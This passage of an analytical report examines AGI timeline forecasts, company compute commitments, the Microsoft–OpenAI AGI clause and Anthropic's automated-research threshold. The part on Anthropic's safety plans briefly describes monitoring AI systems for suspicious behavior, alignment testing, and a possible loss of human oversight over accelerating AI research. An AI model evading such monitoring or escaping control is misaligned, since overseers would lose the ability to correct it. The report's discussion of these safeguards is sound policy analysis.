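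It is also unclear which way the sample is biased. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers optimistic about the field, which would make the dates too early. But staff at the leading AI companies now publish less in the venues AI Impacts draws on, and their absence probably makes the dates later.

Metaculus, a public forecasting site, defines AGI by lists of tests instead of expert agreement. Its question about "weakly general AI" requires one system that can pass a Turing test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, score in the top quarter on SAT mathematics and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. Its question about the first "general AI system" requires a two-hour adversarial Turing test, exam questions, programming problems and a robot that assembles a model car. The assembly task makes this partly a forecast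 about robotics, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out. Because the two questions differ and forecasters can revise their answers at any time, a Metaculus date means little without the question and the day the forecast was recorded.

Respondents to a newer but much smaller survey gave far earlier dates for AGI. The news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 22% said AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. Yet 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

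| Survey | Respondents and date | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Most panelists agree that AI beats 90th-percentile professionals at non-physical work | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts, by task | From a sample of 1,580 researchers, December 2024 | AI does every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, by occupation | From the same sample | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |
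| Cybernews | 103 researchers, October 2026 | AI does a wide range of intellectual tasks as well as a well-trained person | 2029 to 2031, if those who named no date within five years expect it later or never |

### Eighteen months of progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compares forecasts by superforecasters, researchers and company leaders with the progress of the previous 18 months. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Some of the forecasts are his own, because he had joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in August 2025.

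| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026. Todd: 6 hours | Over 3 hours by spring 2026 |
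| Share of work tasks done with AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| GDP and employment | Most forecasters: no large effect yet | No large effect yet |

Todd says most other forecasters expected even less than he did on the first two questions. The time horizon forecasts went wrong fastest. When the spring survey opened, the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview came close to 3.4 hours on 8 May, three days before the survey closed.

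Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, and the fast one continued. He also misread low scores. While scores are low, steady progress tends to multiply them, so a model that goes from 2% to 4% on a benchmark would next score 8%, not the 6% one might expect, and then 16% and 32%. The curve flattens only as the score nears 100%.

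Other forecasters avoided these mistakes. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast in a separate survey was a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the actual score was 40.7%. Those forecasters were also about right on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking test. Todd's forecast of 32% was for a year later, so his error can't be explained by progress that nobody foresaw.

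The longer record doesn't show a constant bias either. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviews the forecasts that 352 researchers made for 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and judges them "just right" overall. So it would be a mistake to subtract a fixed number of years from a survey's date for AGI.

### The missed forecasts on mathematics

Forecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) ran a forecasting tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Domain experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of performing at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and superforecasters gave it a 2.3% chance. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

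According to Todd, the median date in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey for AI to solve an open problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems was about 2054. That is 12 years after the survey's median for AI that does every task better than people, which is odd because such an AI would presumably be better at open problems too. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a bolder forecast, with a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Todd gave a 7% chance by December 2027.

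In 2026, the results came within months of each other. After the unit distance result in May, a mathematician at Anthropic said in July that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in higher dimensions. OpenAI soon announced ten more solved problems, as Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* recounts. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smooth three-dimensional fluid flow can break down in finite time. In October the company released a large batch of further results, including a partial result related to the Riemann hypothesis that had seemed "complete science fiction" to the mathematician Tim Santens, quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026).

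On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude.

Mathematicians have checked the Riemann proof much more thoroughly than the Navier–Stokes one. Alpöge wrote his in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. A valid Lean proof can still fail to prove the intended result if it proves a slightly different theorem or relies on an extra assumption. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities ruled out both after compiling all 175,187 files. They also ran the proof through several independent checkers. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of these checkers have been formally proven never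 to accept an incorrect proof. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo then repeated the checks and found no errors. thezvi notes that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, which may help people understand it.

OpenAI also published a Lean version of its Navier–Stokes proof, but nobody had independently verified it in the days after the announcement, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. In late October, Todd still said it had not been formally validated. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the Millennium prizes, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute has not decided whether Alpöge's proof qualifies for the prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of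 the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

The two proofs also differ in how much people contributed. Alpöge steered Claude toward a promising approach over about six weeks, and Claude then went beyond the mathematics he had mastered. This satisfies the panel's question, which counted substantial help, but someone could argue that AI didn't solve the problem alone. OpenAI's work on Navier–Stokes, with roughly 10,000 agents, looks closer to AI solving it alone, but Tristan Buckmaster of New York University accused the company of copying an unusual approach that he and Alpöge had developed for related equations. OpenAI denied having access to their work, according to The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* (2026). Even on the strictest reading of both cases, the 2054 forecast now looks very bad.

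Todd names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few people who predicted this progress. When Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong, so his confidence about what AI can't soon do deserves less weight, at least in fields where a computer can check the answer. But it would be risky to trust Schmidt's other forecasts just because this one came true. When many people make bold predictions, a few will come true even if no forecaster has special insight.

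Todd and many mathematicians had expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. Understanding AI interviewed more than 20 mathematicians at a congress in Philadelphia in July 2026, and a fair number expected AI to keep complementing human talent. Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal and was joining OpenAI's safety team, was the notable exception. He expected AI to become "robustly superhuman" at his profession very shortly.

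### Company leaders

According to Todd, it was mostly company leaders who were too optimistic, and only slightly. Developments they predicted in six months typically took six to 18 months.

In his best-known short-range forecast, Dario Amodei said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within a year. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a scorecard on an anonymous blog, found that AI had not reached the 90% mark by September 2025. It cites Amodei's later clarification that 70 to 80% of code at Anthropic was AI-assisted, and puts the AI-generated share of new code at just over 30% at Google and 20 to 30% at Microsoft.

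If Amodei meant his own company, his prediction was only slightly early. By January 2026, some of his engineers had stopped writing code themselves. If he meant code everywhere, he was more than slightly too optimistic, because a third is far below 90%. "AI-assisted" is also a weaker standard than "AI-written", since it can include code that a person wrote with a few suggestions from AI.

His earlier forecast about conversation did better. A comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* quotes his 2023 view that within two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even after an hour of talking. GPT-4.5 passed Jones and Bergen's Turing test in 2025, so he was probably about right, although that test lasted only five minutes. Elon Musk did much worse, since the two-year deadline he set in April 2024 passed without any AI that met his standard.

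Even if Todd's rule is right that what leaders forecast for six months away can take up to 18 months, it is ambiguous for longer forecasts. If events take up to three times as long as leaders say, one they place two years away could take six. If events come up to a year late regardless of how far ahead leaders look, it would take at most three. We can't use six-month forecasts to decide between these readings, because both give 18 months. There is some reason to fear the longer delay, since company heads have often seen the next model when they forecast six months ahead, but they can't have seen the models that will exist in 2029.

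### The grading of *AI 2027*

When Lifland and Kokotajlo first graded their scenario *AI 2027* on its predictions for 2025, they put the real pace of progress at about 65% of the scenario's. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) raised that estimate to between 70% and 90% in August 2026. An event that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after its publication, would arrive around February 2028 at 70% of the scenario's pace and by the end of June 2027 at 90%.

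The change between the two gradings implies that progress sped up. If both are averages since April 2025, the first covers nine months and the second covers 16. To raise the average from 65% to between 70 and 90%, progress in the last seven months must have run at 76 to 122% of the scenario's pace. So progress during 2026 may have kept up with a scenario that many readers had found extreme. However, the authors improved their evidence between the gradings, so part of the rise may come from better measurement.

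A single percentage also combines things that moved at different speeds. The *AI 2027* scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic at around $65 billion, well ahead of the scenario, even though the overall pace was slower than predicted. He considers *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. That seems fair for the predictions that have come due so far, which don't include the takeoff.

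### How much a good score is worth

Scoring forecasts before their dates have passed can make unbiased forecasters look too cautious. If ten events are forecast for 2030, and five happen in 2026 and five in 2034, the forecasts are right on average. But a scorer in October 2026 would find five forecasts that were too late and none that were too early. Todd's finding that FrontierMath reached his 2030 level more than three years early has this problem, as does the comparison with 2054. His forecasts for the end of 2025 and 2026 are fairer evidence because those dates had passed or nearly had.

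The evidence from his formal forecasts for the panel is also limited. Three fell within his stated ranges, and two were much too slow. If an unbiased forecaster misses twice, both misses will be on the slow side a quarter of the time. Two misses are also weaker evidence of bias if they share a cause. FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro both consist of hard problems with checkable answers, so one advance in training models on such problems would raise both scores.

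Todd has a stake in the result, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030 and writes a newsletter about preparing for it. Lifland and his colleagues grade their own scenario, and the State of AI Report also grades its own predictions. But Todd reports his failures in detail, including a revenue forecast of $225 billion for the end of 2026 that may turn out too high.

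The width of a forecast's range also matters. In Carlini's *Forecasting AI 2025 update* (2025), readers gave ranges they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about competitive programming, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that at most half could be right, whatever the answer turned out to be. In August, Lifland gave a much wider range for an automated coder, with the middle 80% of his forecast running from June 2027 to October 2070. That range may honestly reflect what he knows, but hardly any result in the next few years could show it to be wrong.

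The hardest step is getting from benchmarks to AGI. The panel's median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Mythos reached 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. If the horizon doubles every seven months, it will reach eight hours by about March 2027, so both dates look late. This suggests that the panel's 2050 date might also be too late, and the experts' average rating of AI's expected impact by 2040 did rise slightly between summer 2025 and spring 2026, from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale.

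But the panel defines AGI as AI that outperforms excellent professionals in *every* non-physical occupation at a tolerable cost, including management and teaching, where success is hard to check. A panelist whose FrontierMath forecast was years too late could still be right that AGI in this sense will take decades. The forecasts closest to an economic definition of AGI are those about GDP and employment, and the forecasters got these right. That is weak evidence about who is right on AGI, though, because Todd, who expected fast progress, had also predicted that most of the economy would carry on as normal for a while.

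## How AI companies have acted on their own timelines

Company leaders can revise an AGI forecast in their next interview, but orders for computing power, contracts with partners and published safety rules are harder to change. When leaders base one of these commitments on a belief about timing, they also have to decide how large a loss they could accept if the date is wrong.

### Why Anthropic limited its purchases

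In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Dwarkesh Patel he had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a data center" was one or two years away, perhaps three. Patel asked why Anthropic wasn't buying far more computing power if he believed that.

Amodei replied that he was much less sure when the money would arrive. He thought large revenues might follow the technology by a year or two, or at a stretch five. But Anthropic has to reserve data centers a year or two before it uses them. Its revenue had grown about tenfold each year, to an annual rate of about $10 billion in early 2026. Two more years at that pace would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of computing power for that date and revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would have $250 billion to pay for it. Amodei said that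 even revenue of $800 billion would leave the company bankrupt.

Anthropic can be this cautious and still be confident in fast progress, because it has to place such orders repeatedly. A company that makes three all-or-nothing bets, each with an 80% chance of success, survives all three only about half the time.

Amodei also argued that profit in this industry depends mostly on errors in predicting demand. In his simplified example, a company pays $100 billion a year for computing power and uses half for research and half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The middle row below shows his example, and the other two rows apply the same ratio of revenue to computing power at different levels of demand.

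| Revenue from customers | Computing power used to serve them | Left for research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $25 billion | $75 billion | Loss of $25 billion |
| $150 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion | Profit of $50 billion |
| $210 billion | $70 billion | $30 billion | Profit of $110 billion |

If AGI or its customers come late, the company has plenty of capacity for research but loses money. If they come early, it makes a large profit but has little capacity left to develop the next model, and a competitor that ordered more may overtake it.

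Patel objected that if banks and drug companies were slow to hire the geniuses, the geniuses could start their own companies or work on better AI. He thought someone who expected AI to take ten years to generate trillions of dollars could make the same purchases as Amodei. Amodei answered that extra research spending brings diminishing returns, and that the industry as a whole was building on the scale he predicted. He guessed that it might build 300 gigawatts in 2029, at $10 to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, or $3 to $4.5 trillion a year in total.

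Patel's objection would be decisive if AI could already run a company or a research program by itself. As long as AI mainly assists people, as METR found it did at Anthropic that autumn, the company that owns it still needs paying customers, and Amodei is right to worry about how quickly they come.

### What demand did next

Anthropic's first error was to underestimate demand. In May, the French technology site Clubic reported Amodei's statement that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of about eightyfold in the first quarter of 2026, when the company had planned capacity for tenfold. This means that revenue roughly tripled in three months and would have had to triple in each of the next three quarters to grow eightyfold over the year.

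Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, up 45% in three months, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its planned share sale. Growth of 45% a quarter is about 4.4-fold a year, slower than the fivefold growth that would have ruined Anthropic if it had ordered for tenfold growth. Revenue was still ahead of plan because of the early surge. Growing tenfold a year from $10 billion in January would have brought revenue to about $42 billion a year by mid-August, and third-quarter revenue was running at $67 billion a year.

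Anthropic therefore turned customers away or limited their use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that the company's prospectus describes demand as consistently exceeding its available computing power. But research didn't suffer in the way Amodei's example would suggest. At least 66% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of the year went to training, research and internal use. The company could afford this because customers paid nearly $7 for each dollar it spent serving them, more than twice the ratio in his example.

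By October Anthropic had also committed to far larger purchases. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity. At the third quarter's growth rate, annualized revenue would exceed that sum in less than four months. If revenue grew 10% a quarter, it would take more than a year. Anthropic also has staff and other costs. According to thezvi, the company had $131 billion on hand, enough to pay $103 billion a year for about 15 months with no revenue. A forecast that is wrong by a year would hurt Anthropic but probably not bankrupt it, unless growth nearly stopped.

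Estimates of the total commitment vary widely. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports up to $567 billion, while MarketWatch calculated $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* explains that Anthropic redacted its own total and that MarketWatch's figure combines firm commitments with spending that may never happen. The same article cites an earlier Reuters report of at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of which Anthropic can't cancel or must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, so more than $400 billion is fixed. Anthropic's customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

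Anthropic's contract with SpaceX is more flexible. It costs $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, and either side can end it with 90 days' notice, according to the investment firm inter.capital. If demand fell short, Anthropic could leave after paying about $3.75 billion more, instead of up to $45 billion over the full term. But SpaceX can leave too, and it would be most tempted to if AGI came early and computing power became scarce. SpaceX also owns a competing AI laboratory, so Anthropic can't safely count on this capacity when it would need it most.

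### OpenAI and Meta

OpenAI made larger promises earlier. In November 2025 Sam Altman spoke of about $1.4 trillion in commitments over eight years. In February 2026 CNBC reported that the company was telling investors it expected to spend roughly $600 billion on computing power by 2030. The two totals cover different periods, so the cut is smaller than it looks, but OpenAI seems to have moved toward a plan its revenue could support. Like Anthropic, it depends on AI sales and investors, and it could lose both at once if there is a long delay.

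Meta can better afford to build computing capacity before it is needed. In October 2025 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that doing so would prepare the company in case superintelligence arrived as early as the most optimistic forecasts. If superintelligence came later, Meta would use the computing power in its existing business, mainly to choose posts and advertisements, and in the worst case it would pause building until its needs caught up with its capacity.

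In July 2026 Zuckerberg said that agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. By his earlier reasoning, the data centers were still not a mistake if better advertising could earn back their cost. But if AGI comes late, much of the equipment could be outdated by then, as Cahn warned, so the advertising business has to make good use of it before then.

The companies' spending is poor evidence of which one expects AGI soonest. Meta can spend more than Anthropic even if both have the same forecast, because it has another use for the equipment and a profitable business to pay for it.

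### The AGI clause

For several years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave the arrival of AGI legal consequences. When Microsoft invested in 2019, it received commercial rights to OpenAI's technology, but not to AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI. TechRadar describes the clause as a vague one that only OpenAI could trigger.

This arrangement gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to deny that it had arrived. If OpenAI owed a partner a fifth of its revenue until AGI, and revenue was $100 billion a year, declaring AGI two years earlier would save it $40 billion. With that much money at stake, the companies could end up in a legal dispute over which of two reasonable definitions of AGI to use.

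OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI by a $100 billion profit standard, which would have made AGI easier to verify because accountants can check a profit. But the standard would have depended on OpenAI's finances as well as its technology. Spending on data centers lowers profit, so OpenAI could have postponed meeting the standard by building more of them.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on new terms, set out in *The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (Microsoft, 2025). If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, including its right to be the only cloud provider through which OpenAI sold access to its models for use in other software. But Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even those developed after AGI.

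Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. With a declaration in 2027, Microsoft would have lost its exclusivity and up to three years of access to the methods, but it would have kept access to the models. That is a much smaller loss than under the original clause. The panel's verdict would still have depended on which definition of AGI it applied.

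The new process lasted six months, and nobody used it. According to Willison's history of the clause, the companies confirmed in a joint statement on 27 February 2026 that the contractual definition and process for AGI were unchanged. They removed the clause on 27 April.

| Terms | Who decided that AGI had arrived | What Microsoft would have lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | Commercial rights to OpenAI's technology |
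| October 2025 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Exclusivity, and access to research methods if before 2030 |
| Since April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing |

Microsoft now has a non-exclusive license through 2032 and a capped share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, neither of which depends on AGI, according to the blog monkfrom.earth. OpenAI can sell through any cloud. Microsoft will have four years of rights to AGI if it arrives in 2028, but if it arrives in 2034, after the license expires, Microsoft will have to negotiate a new one or rely on its own models.

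The blog interprets the change as the industry's first legal recognition that AGI is a long process and not an event. Or the two companies may simply not have wanted billions of dollars to depend on an argument about a word. Fixed dates let both plan without agreeing on what AGI is. Anyone who writes AGI into a contract today faces the same problem, and these two companies have the most experience with it.

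### OpenAI's research intern

On the day of the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI also announced two goals for automating its own research: an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Altman said the company might totally fail to meet them.

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached the first goal. It defined the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People would still set the research priorities.

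That definition covers the kind and length of the work but not how often the system must succeed. By October, OpenAI's agents finished about a third of tasks of four to eight hours without help. Extrapolating from the company's October success rates with METR's type of curve gives a rough estimate of 18% for a task of three working days. Even a low success rate can be useful if a researcher can quickly tell good work from bad and start several attempts at once, and a human intern also needs supervision. OpenAI could fairly say that it had built something like an intern, although a stricter reading of "does" would have led to a different conclusion. OpenAI also chose the definition, took the measurements and announced the result itself.

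The second goal is much harder. In November OpenAI still reported strong progress toward an AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment (making AI act as people intend) by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. Its October success rates implied a 50% horizon of a little over two hours. If that doubles every four to five months, it will reach about 24 to 42 hours by March 2028, or three to five working days. An automated researcher would also have to choose worthwhile projects and abandon bad ones, and horizons don't measure that ability. To meet the goal without another generous definition, OpenAI probably needs faster progress or judgment that improves faster than task length.

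If OpenAI reached its goal a year late, it would lose some credibility, but it could sell customers the computing power it had reserved for automated researchers. Reaching the goal a year early would be harder to manage, because AI would be running much of the company's research in early 2027, possibly before the company had worked out how to supervise it. A public target helps outsiders prepare only if the company's safety work has deadlines at least as early.

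### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has tied some of its safety work to the measured pace of progress instead of a date. Its first safety policy, in September 2023, was stricter. The company promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe, according to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev. Anthropic dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026.

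The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July has a threshold for automated research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets it if a model could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of progress doubles, so that one year brings as much as two years would have brought before.

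A doubled pace counts only if AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it and the trend seems likely to bring even greater acceleration. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect without much help from AI and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. The doubling applies to the total pace, including progress not due to AI, so the threshold could have been met even if AI alone accounts for a factor of 1.7, as the AI Futures Project estimates.

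Anthropic can meet the threshold by either observing a doubling of the pace or expecting one. Expectations matter because a model's scores reflect research that its developers did months earlier. If scores lag the research by three months and the pace has doubled, the company is already ahead of its latest results by what would have taken six months at the old pace.

Anthropic's assessment changed quickly in the autumn. In August it still estimated that the speed-up was less than twofold. METR thought the mid-July models might already have crossed the threshold, though Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

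METR had been more critical of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. METR wrote in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion.

In its first prospectus, on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors it had determined that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

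The day before, Anthropic had published a safety document for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. But the determination is hard to check because Anthropic hasn't said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and it made METR leave out its forecasts for them.

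In August, thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* predicted that if a model crossed a company's threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the company would change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic did neither, which counts in its favor. But it put the news in a document for investors, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page.

### What the threshold changes

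Meeting the threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop or slow down, but the company plans to have several protections in place by then. It wants to record all critical AI development inside the company and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behavior by staff or AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research and systematic tests of whether its models are aligned, including studies of their inner workings. It wants its own testers to find more ways around its products' safeguards than all the outsiders in its reward programs combined.

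Anthropic keeps these plans separate from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. The pause in its 2023 policy would have applied regardless of what competitors did. Under the current policy, the company commits to preparing for faster progress and reporting on it.

If the acceleration comes earlier than Anthropic expects, its monitoring and security may not be ready when AI is doing much of the research. In its filing, the company admits that it may lose sight of processes that then become hard for any group of people to understand and control. If the acceleration fades, Anthropic will have spent money on security that it could have put off for a year. It still makes sense for the company to count expected progress and risk a false alarm, because most of that security would be useful against thieves and careless agents anyway.

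### Pacing the frontier

On 12 September, while METR's staff were working inside Anthropic, Amodei published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that AI companies host embedded outside evaluators, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to hosting evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would host them too.

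METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic grew out of an earlier arrangement, not this commitment, as Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish explained in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He still cited the work as an example of why such evaluators are a good idea.

Some reviewers had much weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future because Anthropic has since announced wider access for independent evaluators. Better access would let outside evaluators notice an acceleration sooner, but they would have no power to stop it.

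Anthropic will not slow down alone. thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will host the evaluators but regards the rest of the pacing plan as something for the whole industry. thezvi also reads it as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Anthropic may sincerely want a slowdown, but if it builds as fast as it can until its rivals agree to one, the result until then is the same as if it didn't want one.

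A slowdown would also affect the company's purchases of computing power. For a company with more than $400 billion in fixed payments, a coordinated one-year delay could look much like a forecast of AGI that is wrong by a year, an error that Amodei told Patel could bankrupt a company. The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models during a slowdown and give customers some of the capacity it now uses for research. In the first half of 2026 it had more demand than it could serve, so the extra sales might have paid for much of the delay. But the commitments in the prospectus are much larger than its spending then, and each new contract makes a long slowdown more expensive for it.

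## How a company can weigh an AGI claim in its planning

Most companies that plan around AI have to decide how much to change in response to public statements, such as Marc Andreessen's "AGI is already here". They don't have Anthropic's internal data or Meta's profits.

An imaginary company sells AI agents to accounting firms. It rents its servers by the year and must order its 2027 servers in December 2026. All the figures for this company, including its probabilities, are illustrative.

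### Turning the claim into an event

The test Andreessen gave Joe Rogan measures the quality of answers, but this company sells finished work, so its planners replace "AGI" with an event that would change their business. They write: "An agent on sale on 31 December 2026 can finish, without help, at least 80% of the jobs that take a skilled accountant two days, well enough that a senior accountant would sign the work."

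An agent could pass this test and still be unable to teach a class or run a warehouse, but that doesn't matter here because the company sells neither service. The date allows more time than Andreessen's claim needs, since he said that AGI had arrived by about February.

The automated coder is a good model for such an event because it describes a choice an employer would make, but Lifland and colleagues have had trouble finding a measurement that corresponds to it. In August, they wrote that nobody knows which time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They subtract one from this factor so that no speed-up counts as zero, which means that going from 1.5 times to twice as fast is one doubling, and going from twice to three times as fast is the next. A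 planner who picks an event because somebody already publishes a number for it may run into the same trouble they had with horizons.

### What the speaker would have said anyway

Before they consider Andreessen's statement, the planners think there is a 20% chance that their event is true. That may be generous, since OpenAI's agents succeed alone on only about a third of research tasks that take people four to eight hours. To update the 20%, they use Bayes' rule:

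new odds = old odds × (chance of the statement if the event is true ÷ chance of the statement if it is false)

Suppose planners put the probability that AGI is here at 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, and think Andreessen had an 80% chance of saying it is here if that is true and a 60% chance if it is false. Dividing 80% by 60% gives about 1.33. Multiplying the odds by that ratio raises them to 1 to 3, so the planners' belief rises only to 25%.

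The 60% is high because Andreessen judges AGI by answers rather than finished work, invests in AI, and has favored building it regardless of his view of the models. It isn't higher because he sometimes says the opposite, as in 2024, when he said the models were hitting a ceiling. On the same numbers, his silence would have halved the odds and lowered the belief to 11%. When an enthusiast is likely to make a claim whether or not it is true, planners learn more if he doesn't make it.

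Because the claim is about the present, the company can also test it. It could give an agent five recent two-day jobs and ask a senior accountant to grade the results without knowing who did the work. If the agent's true success rate is 80%, it has a 74% chance of finishing at least four of the five. If its true rate is 50%, the chance is 19%. Four or more successes are therefore about four times as likely at the 80% rate, and would raise the original 20% probability to 50%. Three or fewer would lower it to about 8%.

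A trial of five jobs is still too small to reliably identify an agent that falls slightly short of an 80% completion rate. An agent with a true rate of 70% would have a 53% chance of finishing at least four jobs, so planners would learn about as little from that result as they did from Andreessen's statement. They would need a larger sample to distinguish the two rates.

### Lessons from stock analysts

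Financial economists have studied how far a stake distorts what a well-informed person says. When a company first sells shares to the public, it pays an investment bank, the underwriter, to arrange the sale. The bank also employs analysts who tell investors which shares to buy. *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (Michaely and Womack, 1999) examined 391 American companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. At the time, underwriters had to wait 25 days before commenting on a new company. In the month after this waiting period, the lead underwriters' analysts issued 50% more buy recommendations than analysts at other firms did.

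Over the two years from the first day of trading, the shares that underwriters recommended did worse than those that other analysts recommended, by more than 50 percentage points. Underwriters learn a great deal about a company while preparing the sale, so if that knowledge had been the main reason for their extra recommendations, those recommendations should have predicted returns better. Lack of skill alone doesn't explain the gap, because at 12 of 14 brokerage firms, recommendations of other banks' clients led to better returns than recommendations of the firm's own clients.

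Investors partly allowed for the underwriters' conflict of interest. Adjusted for company size, share prices rose by 2.7% when an underwriter recommended buying and by 4.4% when anyone else did. Given the later returns, investors should have discounted the underwriters' recommendations more.

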